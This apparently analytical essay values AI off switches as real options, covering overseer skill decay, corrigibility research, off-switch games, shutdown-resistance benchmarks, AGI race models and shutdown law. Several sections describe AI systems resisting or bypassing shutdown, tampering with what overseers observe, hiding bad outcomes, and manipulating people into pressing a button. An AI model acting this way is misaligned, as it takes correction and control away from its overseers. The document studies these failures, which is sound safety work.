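Medicine provides the most direct evidence of such a decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at several centres before and after doctors began routinely using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it.

The fall in detection may not reflect a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for growths. Other measures, including the number of adenomas per procedure, showed no significant fall. The paper also cites older studies in which calculators improved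 students' mathematical skills, so people don't always get worse at what a tool does for them.

Older evidence comes from aviation. Simulator tests by Casner and colleagues (2014) suggest that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the mental skills that flying by hand requires, such as working out what has gone wrong and what to do next. Those mental skills are probably the ones that matter most for an AI overseer, because knowing when to press the button is harder than pressing it and takes practice. A study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots found that recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did.

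Some regulators therefore require recent practice. A US airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every year, reactor operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

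Encouraging practice without recording it is less reliable. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Loss of skill can also reduce the value of the fallback. If an insurer's claims staff get worse at handling claims without AI, the option's strike price falls. Suppose the fallback loses 10 in value, so the system's mean advantage rises from 10 to 20. Even a perfect switch is then worth 1.67 instead of 3.96. The AI system appears to have improved, but it hasn't changed, and the insurer is worse off whenever its staff have to handle claims without AI.

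### When lost capacity doesn't come back

In Gan and Gan's model, training can always rebuild skill, and most of the gap between the three organisations closes within ten periods. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, considers what happens if rebuilding gets harder as less skill remains. Let *z*, between 0 and 1, be an organisation's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems. Let *s* be the amount of searching, diagnosing and experimenting that people still do themselves. Capacity changes at the rate

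*ηsz*ᵞ(1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*.

The first term is the capacity that people build by using it, and the second is the capacity they lose through routine work. The constants *η* and *ρ* set the speeds of the two processes. The crucial assumption is that *γ* is greater than 1, which means that an hour of practice achieves less when little capacity is left. Battu justifies this by arguing that people learn from mentors, established routines and institutional memory, which an organisation may also have lost.

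This assumption creates a threshold above which capacity settles at a high level and below which it falls toward zero. AI that does people's thinking for them lowers *s*, which raises the threshold and reduces the high level until the two meet and no stable level above zero remains. In Battu's illustration, this happens when AI use passes 58% of its maximum.

Whether reversing the automation then helps depends on how much capacity the organisation has left. With the illustration's numbers, an organisation that stops using AI completely will recover if it still has at least about 5% of its maximum capacity. If it only cuts AI use to half the maximum, it needs about 29%. Below the relevant threshold, capacity keeps falling even after the change. The organisation would then have to rebuild capacity directly, through apprenticeships or protected practice, until it was back above the threshold.

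Battu hasn't fitted these numbers to data, and if *γ* is below 1, recovery is smooth and there is no trap. Rebuilding plausibly gets harder at a claims desk whose last experienced assessor has retired, but less so where an organisation can hire trained people from elsewhere. An AI system that asks people for their own diagnosis before giving an answer could also raise *s* and strengthen their capacity. If the trap is real, though, a decision to stop maintaining people's ability to use the switch is close to irreversible.

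### What belongs in the carrying cost

An organisation that budgets only for software to stop the system will leave out much of what a working switch costs. Its carrying cost should include:

- Practice without the AI, including the output lost while people work more slowly. The detection target should determine how much practice they need.
- Enough staff to give each decision proper attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue.
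- A fallback that does some real work, such as a claims desk that handles a small share of claims, with current records and at least one person who can train others.
- Drills in which people deal with planted errors, lose the automated checker without warning, and move the full workload to the fallback. The organisation should record hits, false alarms and the time the handover takes.

Practice is the easiest of these to cut because its benefit comes later. Suppose the overseer in the running example starts with an *h* of 80% and an *f* of 10%. Practice costs 0.5 per period, and without it *h* falls by a tenth each period while *f* stays the same. Cancelling practice loses 0.32 in the first period, less than the 0.5 it saves, so a manager who looks only at that period would wrongly cancel it. The loss rises to 0.60 in the second period, and after eight periods the switch is worth nothing.

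The full carrying cost will sometimes exceed the value of the switch. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second independent checker, or can safely delay decisions or suspend the service. If it has none of these options, it might limit the deployment to work that its fallback can handle.

It is dangerous to cancel the practice and keep deploying as though the switch still worked. Green similarly argues that human oversight policies give governments a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms. Suppose a system has a mean value of −10, so that it is worth running only with a good switch. If *h* has fallen to 30% and *f* is 10%, running it is worth −6.2, so the organisation would do better not to deploy it.

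## What if the system can affect its own off switch?

Unlike a share, which doesn't react when somebody buys a put on it, an AI system might react to its off switch, because shutting it down usually stops it from reaching its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown. The system doesn't need anything like a fear of death. A claims system that aims only to clear a backlog will clear more claims by staying on, and a version with enough access and planning ability might find a way to prevent a shutdown.

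A system with an incentive to resist shutdown will not necessarily resist. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so staying on could serve one goal and conflict with another. Whether a particular system resists depends on the goals it acquired in training and on what it believes about the people who can shut it down.

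### When would a system defer?

In the off-switch game, a robot that shares the human's aims but is unsure what they are has a reason to let the human decide. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that this reason disappears once the human's decisions are too noisy. In the running example, this happens above a noise level *β* of 20, which is also where the switch stops having any value to the overseer. So a system with the overseer's aims and beliefs would bypass the switch only when the overseer was better off without it, and the danger comes from systems whose aims or beliefs differ from the overseer's.

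A confident system may bypass people because of a very slight doubt about them. In the second hotel example from Neth, asking Alice gains the assistant only 0.5, so if it thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will mislead it, it does better to book without asking. In the first example, where asking gains 8, the limit would be about 31%. Bypassing people is reasonable if the system's confidence is justified, but it could be disastrous if the confidence is misplaced and the decision is irreversible. Neth adds that systems that dislike ambiguity may avoid even free information about what people want, and so have no reason to ask.

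A difference in information can have the same effect. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant can run code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
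|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on version 2, which gives an average of 1. The user does better, with an average of 1.75, if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. But an outside overseer might not be able to distinguish this behavior from a bad system evading control.

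If the assistant could pass on everything it knew, always asking would again be optimal. But giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, sometimes makes it optimal for the assistant to ask less often.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that if a system can learn what people want by means other than the switch, it may do best to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide what to do.

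AI systems that each obey when running alone can also become disobedient when they run together. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If the other system is off, each earns 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting at once. If both are on and both wait, each earns 6. But if one acts at once, the other earns 2 by waiting and 3 by acting too. With these invented payoffs, a system should stop waiting if it estimates that the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Testing each system alone would not reveal the problem.

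### Failures that coincide with losses

In an example from Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a programming error gives a system the wrong goal with probability 10%. In half of those cases, the error leads the system to an action that loses 50. When the human orders it to stop, it carries on because its faulty goal makes stopping look like a mistake. The error that causes the loss also makes the system ignore the switch, so adding a switch doesn't make the system worth running.

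A command that stops the system whatever it concludes would solve this problem and let the human earn at least 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can bypass that command, running it loses money again.

Suppose the switch in the running example fails whenever the system is more than 20 worse than the fallback. This happens in the worst 6.7% of outcomes, which contribute

20 × φ(1.5) − 10 × Φ(−1.5) = 2.59 − 0.67 = 1.92

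to the switch's value, or 49% of it.

| When the switch fails | Switch value |
|---|---|
| Never | 3.96 |
| In a random 6.7% of warranted shutdowns | 3.69 |
| In a random 22% of warranted shutdowns | 3.10 |
| In the worst 6.7% of all outcomes, which are 22% of warranted shutdowns | 2.03 |

This switch works 93% of the time when tried at random moments, so a tester might value it at 3.69. It works 78% of the time when shutdown is warranted, which would put its value at 3.10. Both values are too high, because the switch prevents only 51% of the losses that a perfect one would prevent. A useful test should therefore weight each failure by the loss it would allow.

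It is hard to test whether an off switch will work when it is needed. People mostly test a switch during ordinary work, since staging a real disaster would be reckless, and a system may have no reason to resist when little is at stake. Even a thousand successful shutdowns of harmless systems would be little evidence that the switch would work on a system with a faulty goal.

The error is worse if the switch is the only reason to deploy. If the system is on average 10 worse than the fallback, running it with a perfect switch is worth 3.96. If the switch fails whenever the system is more than 20 worse than the fallback, running it is worth −6.17, and the organisation should stay with the fallback.

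### Influencing what the overseer sees

A system can also affect the information the overseer uses to decide, without touching the off switch itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites earlier work in which even a system that shares the human's aims sometimes has an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

If a system makes every result look 20 better than it is and the overseer doesn't know, the overseer shuts the system down only when the true value is below −20, so the switch is worth 1.92. If the system instead hides only the outcomes below −20, the switch is worth 2.03, the same as if the system had disabled the switch in those cases.

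An overseer who suspects distortion but can't tell how much there is will get less information from every report. In option terms, less uncertainty is resolved before the overseer has to decide. If the share of variance resolved in time falls from 75% to 25%, the switch's value falls from 3.03 to 0.83, even if the button always works. Making the button more reliable wouldn't help. The overseer would do better to get records that the system can't alter.

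### Designing systems that accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference, which compensates a system for being shut down. If nobody presses the button, the system receives its ordinary payoff *N*. If somebody does, it receives a payoff *S* for shutting down properly, plus

E[*N* | not pressed] − E[*S* | pressed].

The extra term compensates the system so that its expected payoff is the same whether or not people press the button. Too little compensation would give the system a reason to prevent a shutdown, while too much might lead it to deliberately do harm to make people press the button.

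Even exact compensation has two serious flaws. First, the system won't give up anything to keep its switch working. If it writes software to control building machinery, for example, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. Second, it behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average, but building a device that presses the button after tails appears to be worth 10, because the system counts only the cases in which the button stays unpressed. Such a system might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

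Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the system's own goal. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. This is attractive in option terms because the switch would work best when other controls had failed. But Soares and colleagues' objection to excessive compensation also applies here, because a system that can't reach its own button might manipulate people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it seems.

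Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent prefers some courses of action to others of the same length, but has no preference between courses of different lengths. It should therefore have no reason to give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in which agents trained this way collected coins in small grid worlds and scored near-optimally on the researchers' measures of usefulness and neutrality.

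Thorstad objects that these measures hide a loss of performance. In one example, an ordinary agent presses a button that gives it three extra moves and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only some of the time. If extra running time is valuable and nobody objects to it, this neutrality is wasteful. The neutral agent would probably also give up nothing to repair a broken switch, which is the first flaw of utility indifference.

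Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain from the task can outweigh it. They acknowledge that this priority would be hard to learn from data about people's preferences. Soares and colleagues warn that a system told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

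Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Because the task's value has an upper limit, the higher objectives need only large weights, not infinite ones. Nayebi proves that an ideal agent of this kind always waits for approval. For an agent that learns its objectives imperfectly, the chance of failure in a single decision is at most

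*ε* × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where *ε* combines errors in its objectives and its planning, and the Δs are the safety margins between the weights. With margins of 1 and an *ε* of 0.01, the limit is 3%.

This limits how often the agent fails, but the failures could still come at the worst times. In the running example, the worst 3% of outcomes account for 27% of the switch's value. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit also assumes an overseer who always stops the agent whenever necessary, and real overseers often don't. Asking for their approval every time takes a lot of their attention. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever resist, although people can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

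Special designs may not be necessary. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows how a system would respond to an urgent request to stop, because the theorem concerns agents that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This reasoning is plausible for a system with roughly the right goals, but it offers little protection against the faulty goal in Carey's example.

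### How often do current systems resist?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on software work, using a total of 63,000 shutdown requests. The models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% in another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting.

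If these rates applied to warranted shutdowns in the running example, Qwen's failures would reduce the option's value by 0.46 if they were spread evenly and by 1.22 if they all occurred in the worst cases. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the reductions would be only 0.01 and 0.05. For the most compliant models, then, the main uncertainty is whether failure rates would stay this low in a dangerous situation.

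The tests can't settle this. They measured whether a model stopped when asked, not whether it would try to prevent the request, and the models were pursuing goals people had given them. The benchmark tasks were also easy to recognise as tests. The recorded developer sessions were more realistic, since AI judges rated them about as likely to be tests as transcripts of real use.

Earlier experiments found much more resistance. In one by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, three leading models kept working past an announced shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions, rather than a drive for self-preservation, therefore explain at least some of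 the behaviour.

The reasons models gave in Biyani and colleagues' tests also suggest more ordinary explanations. Some models cited doubts that the request was genuine, the priority of the task or work that was nearly done, though these may not be the real causes. Doubts about the request can't be the whole explanation, because 61% of the failures in developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine.

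The value of the shutdown option depends on why a model resists. If a model resists because its task is nearly complete, it will probably do so about as often when it is useful as when it is harmful. A model with a faulty goal is more likely to resist when it is doing the most damage. Thorstad notes that Schlatter and colleagues' task involved no significant harm, and concludes that it provides little evidence that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. For the same reason, it provides little evidence that they would comply.

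A system also has to ignore people with no right to stop it. When models couldn't check where a request came from, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 forged requests. Fable 5 stopped for only one, but it also failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests on the second set of tasks. When it could verify requests, it complied with all the genuine ones. In the running example, failing to comply with a random 23% of warranted shutdowns would reduce the value by 0.91, so a verification system could be well worth paying for.

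### Corrigibility or a stronger switch?

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that would resist people if it could, because a very capable system may find a way around any restriction. They compare adding restrictions to installing a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread. Carey is more favourable to a separate stopping mechanism, because it can depend on one small, verified component instead of requiring every part of the system's goals and beliefs to be correct. These positions are compatible, since external switches make most sense when the system can't interfere with them, and corrigibility matters more as systems get better at finding ways around such switches.

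Suppose the switch in the running example fails in the worst 6.7% of outcomes, so that deployment is worth 12.03. An external mechanism that stops the system in half of those cases adds 0.96 and is worth buying if it costs less than that. A corrigible design that works in all of them adds 1.92, but it may reduce the system's performance. The overseer should accept a reduction of up to about 2.9 in the system's mean value. This is more than 1.92 because the lower performance has no effect when the system is off. If the design has only an even chance of working in the worst cases, the limit falls to about 1.2. Accepting lower performance for corrigibility therefore makes sense only with some evidence that the design will work when the system is doing serious harm.

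An organisation can also buy both measures. If each works in half of the worst cases and they fail independently, the switch is worth 3.48. If the same flaw defeats both, the switch is worth 2.99, no more than with one measure. So the second measure should rely on different assumptions from the first. For example, if the system has already been trained to defer, adding a stopping mechanism outside its control helps more than adding more of the same training.

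## What if the holder of the switch does not bear the loss?

An organisation often pays for an off switch that would mainly protect other people. If an insurer's claims system wrongly refuses thousands of payments, most of the loss falls on customers. But the insurer pays for all the monitoring, trained staff and fallback that a working switch requires.

### Private and social value

In the running example, a perfect switch is worth 3.96 per period. Suppose the insurer keeps the whole gain when the system beats the fallback but bears a tenth of the loss when it does worse. The switch is worth only 0.40 to the insurer. At a carrying cost of 2, keeping it would leave society as a whole 1.96 better off but the insurer 1.60 worse off.

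The same gap can lead a firm to deploy a system that it should not. If the mean is −10, the choices have the following values.

| Choice | Value to the insurer | Value to everyone, including the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the fallback | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy with a switch that costs 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Deploy without a switch | 2.56 | −10 |

The insurer's best choice is the worst one for everyone taken together. Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt AI too early for a similar reason.

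A firm that does have a switch may use it too late. In the earlier hazard model, someone who bears the whole loss should pause the system once the probability that it is dangerous passes 5%. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss would wait until 50%. If a month's pause also cost the firm 4 because customers left for a rival, it would never pause, because running even a system it knew to be dangerous would cost it only 2 a month in expected losses.

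The one-tenth figure is invented. Lawsuits and bad publicity may raise a firm's share of the loss, and the firm bears the full loss if an agent deletes the firm's own records. The gap between the firm's loss and the total loss is probably widest for harms larger than the firm's assets, since a company worth 100 can't pay for a loss of 1,000 whatever the law requires.

### Rivals and the value of waiting

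Competition also makes waiting less attractive. With 20% volatility and a 5% discount rate, McDonald and Siegel's rule was to invest when benefits reach 186% of costs. If a rival may take the opportunity at any moment, the threshold falls to 133% at a rate of 20% a year and to 115% at a rate of 100% a year.

This treats the rival's move as a random event, but a real rival responds to the firm's plans, and each has a reason to move just before the other. In *Option Exercise Games* (2002), Grenadier found that competition can push firms to invest close to the point where a project breaks even, which removes nearly all the value of waiting.

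Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. Huisman and Kort (2003) and Weeds (2002) modelled the trade-off between getting in first and avoiding an expensive mistake. In Weeds's model, two firms competing for a patent may both hold back if uncertainty is high enough. Weeds compared them to marathon runners who pace one another before the final sprint.

In these models, a firm whose investment fails loses only the money it put in, but a failed AI system could also harm the rival that waited.

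### A race towards a shared disaster

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies this idea to two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the prize, *I* the leader's investment and *π* the probability that the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss of *D*. The follower receives a share *S* of the prize if all goes well. The expected payoffs are

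leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines. A country that compares leading with following therefore ignores it, because it would suffer the disaster either way. Leading is better than following when the prize exceeds

*I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only when the prize exceeds

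[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*].

Suppose the investment is 10, the probability of safety is 0.8, the disaster costs each country 100 and the winner takes the whole prize. The rivals deploy once the prize reaches 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At a prize of 25, for example, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20. If the disaster were ten times as bad, deployment would have a positive expected value only above 262.5, but the rivals would still deploy from 12.5.

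Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts people to the danger, wouldn't by itself slow the race, and could speed it up if each country thinks its own system is safer. A country that rates its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75% would deploy if the prize were at least 6.25. If it rated its rival's chance at 70%, it would deploy even without a prize, to keep the rival from going first.

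The model has no off switch, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader could build a switch that prevents half of the disasters. The switch would be worth 10 to each country, or 20 in total, but the leader would pay the whole cost and so would spend at most 10 on it. With more countries at risk, the leader's share of the benefit would be smaller.

### Does the race have to happen?

Tan presents this as a real options model, but neither threshold depends on volatility. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan's May 2026 revision, acknowledges this and treats it as a strength, because the results hold however the prize changes over time. However, it also means the model doesn't value the option to wait. Waiting improves safety in the model, yet the thresholds take the level of safety as given. If more research raised *π* from 0.8 to 0.9, the suicide region would shrink to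 between 11.1 and 22.2. A full option model would weigh that improvement against the risk that the rival moves first.

The result depends heavily on what each country expects the other to do. At a prize of 25, a country that deploys first expects to lose 10, while one that waits loses nothing as long as its rival also waits. Neither therefore has a reason to deploy if it trusts the other to wait. That trust is hard to maintain if the prize is growing. Once the prize passes 37.5, a country expects to gain from deploying even if its rival waits, so each would want to deploy slightly before that point to avoid coming second. Its rival would then want to move slightly earlier still, and this reasoning can lower the prize at which the race starts to 12.5.

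Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much the expectation matters, because the two cases differ only in what happens to a country that waits. If waiting preserves the peace, Tan's threshold for a first strike is [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*, which is again 37.5 with these numbers and rises with the size of the disaster.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a less gloomy result. In their model, two countries choose between a cautious approach and a faster, riskier one. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country is cautious, its chance of winning is *x*, which is below one half. If either country takes the faster approach, both bear a cost *c*. Racing against a cautious rival brings an expected gain of

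(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16. When *c* is below 16, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 16, mutual caution and a mutual race are both stable. The size of the danger matters here because the countries can avoid it if both are cautious, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already under way and somebody will deploy.

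Other work also leaves room for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better choice for both sides. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks accumulating on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's model is probably best read as a description of what happens after trust has failed, rather than as proof that it must fail.

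### When the firm controls the news

An authority with its own switch may still depend on the firm for information. Suppose a system is equally likely to be worth 30 more or 10 less to the public than the fallback, and the firm profits from running it either way. A regulator who learned which was true in time to act would have a switch worth 5. But the firm runs the safety tests and publishes only good results.

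If there is a 60% chance that the firm has a result, the firm's silence raises the probability that the system is bad from 50% to 71%. The system is still worth 1.4 on average, so the regulator leaves it on. The regulator would also leave it on after a good result, so the switch is worth nothing. If the firm had to publish every result, the switch would be worth 3.

The longer the firm publishes nothing, the more likely it is to be hiding a bad result. If the firm has still published nothing once the chance that it has a result exceeds two thirds, the regulator should shut the system down. If a result arrives with probability 30% in each month, the chance passes two thirds in the fourth month. If the regulator is certain that the firm has a result, silence is as informative as a bad result.

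The firm can still gain from choosing when to publish test results. It only needs to hold back a bad result until so many customers depend on the system that withdrawing it is impractical. Fixing the publication date before anyone runs the tests would prevent this, as would using outside testers who can publish without the firm's permission.

### Who can order a shutdown?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so the fine alone might not persuade a company to withdraw its most profitable model.

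The United States has no equivalent statute, but Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create one in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down such systems.

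The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
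- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

For the second kind, an order would come after much of the harm was done. For the other three, the government could act before anyone suffers serious harm, if somebody notices and reports the incident. Companies would have 15 days to report it, which is a long time for a fast-moving failure.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so a shutdown under the bill would keep open the option to restart the model.

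The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more than the maximum penalty each day it left the model on. The government could also ask a court to intervene, so the company couldn't count on being able to keep the model running by paying the penalty. Failing to maintain the required shutdown capability would cost up to $2 million a day.

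The bill had not passed by 26 November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that day that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to approve it before the session ended.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government had already stopped two leading models without such a law. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone on 12 June in response to a government order about foreign nationals. The order came in a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that it covered even the company's foreign employees. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

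The authorities exercised the option to shut down the model and then reversed the decision, with access returning 19 days later. This showed that a government can stop a leading model quickly, at least when the developer complies, and that the developer can restart it. It did not show that the shutdown was worth its cost.

Customers everywhere lost a service they had already begun to use, and had no way of knowing when it would return. Their direct loss was the value of the two models over 19 days, minus the value of whatever they used instead. Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If so, customers had good substitutes and probably lost less than the disruption suggests. But those substitutes were also available to anyone who wanted to misuse the models, which reduces the benefit of the shutdown.

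The order may also have made future shutdowns harder to predict. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. The government apparently acted on Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), without a formal test or agreed threshold. It was already in conflict with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether its motive was safety. A company that can't predict what will trigger a shutdown can't do much to avoid one, so the threat gives it little reason to make its systems safer.

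The legal basis was weak as well. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export law is a strained fit. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. The government's switch is less reliable if a court might strike down an order.

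The government has since moved towards checking models before release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Checks before release avoid the disruption of suddenly withdrawing a model, but they can't catch faults that appear only in use.

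### Would liability help?

Liability gives a firm a reason to care about other people's losses. If the insurer had to compensate its customers in full, the switch would be worth 3.96 to it instead of 0.40, and it would keep the switch at a carrying cost of 2. Liability works best for harms that courts can trace and firms can afford to pay for.

Full liability can also make a firm too cautious. Suppose a system yields 1 a month, but the firm receives only 0.4 and its users enjoy the rest. If the firm bears the whole loss from a disaster, it will pause the system when the probability of danger passes 2%, not 5%.

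In Tan's race, liability breaks the symmetry because only the leader pays it. The December 2025 draft gives the amount needed to close the suicide region as

*S* × [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/(1 − *S*).

The formula can't be right, because it requires no liability when the winner takes everything and *S* is zero. Tan's own payoff equations imply that the leader must then be liable for the full loss *D*, on top of the loss it suffers itself. The May 2026 revision drops the formula and sets a stricter target, under which the rivals should deploy only when it benefits them jointly. This requires liability of 2*D*. The table uses the earlier numbers.

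| Change to the race | The rivals deploy once the prize reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Leader liable for 100 | 37.5 |
| Leader liable for 200 | 62.5 |
| Follower receives 10% of the prize | 15.6 |
| Follower receives 40% of the prize | 62.5 |

Nobody could collect such a payment after a disaster that destroyed the courts. Tan therefore suggests that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Tan concedes that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin. But in the equations, the leader pays only if the system proves unsafe. Losing 40 for certain would have the same effect as the 20% chance of paying 200 in this example, so the deposit could be much smaller than Tan's rule implies.

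A more serious problem is that no regulator has authority over both countries. If only one country imposes liability of 100 on its developers, they will wait until the prize reaches 37.5, while their rival deploys at 12.5. The careful country would lose the prize and still suffer the same disaster.

### Sharing the prize

A country has less reason to race if it will do well even in second place. With the numbers above, giving the follower 10% of the prize achieves very little. The follower must receive 40% to close the suicide region, or about 49% if the disaster causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100.

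Tan proposes a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to share very large profits from AI. To have the effect it has in the model, the clause must pay the rival. A clause that paid poor countries or the public instead would leave the second-placed country with almost as much reason to race. Military or political dominance is also harder to share than money, and a winner that had it could refuse to honour the agreement.

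If the follower's share reaches one half, each country would rather let the other pay for development. Tan accepts some excess delay because the loss from delay is limited, while the loss from a disaster may not be. That is reasonable if the disaster is global, but less so for an ordinary product that would help many people.

### A public switch

A public authority can count everybody's losses, and it can act when a firm has no reason to. But its officials don't bear all the consequences of their decisions either. Suppose an official takes the full blame for a disaster but feels only a tenth of the benefit that users lose in a pause. In the hazard model, that official would pause a system when the probability of danger passed 0.5%, a threshold ten times too low. A government racing another country has the opposite incentive, because it wants its own developers to win.

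Published triggers and quick appeals can limit both problems. The bill is better than the June order in this respect, although its definition of an unintended goal could cover many minor faults. The bill would require the Secretary's response to be proportionate and the rules for companies to account for the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

A legal duty to maintain a switch also makes an unwilling firm pay for one, but only for the parts the law requires. The bill requires a technical capability, so a company might comply with software while letting its trained staff and fallback disappear. Inspectors would therefore need to watch a full shutdown drill.

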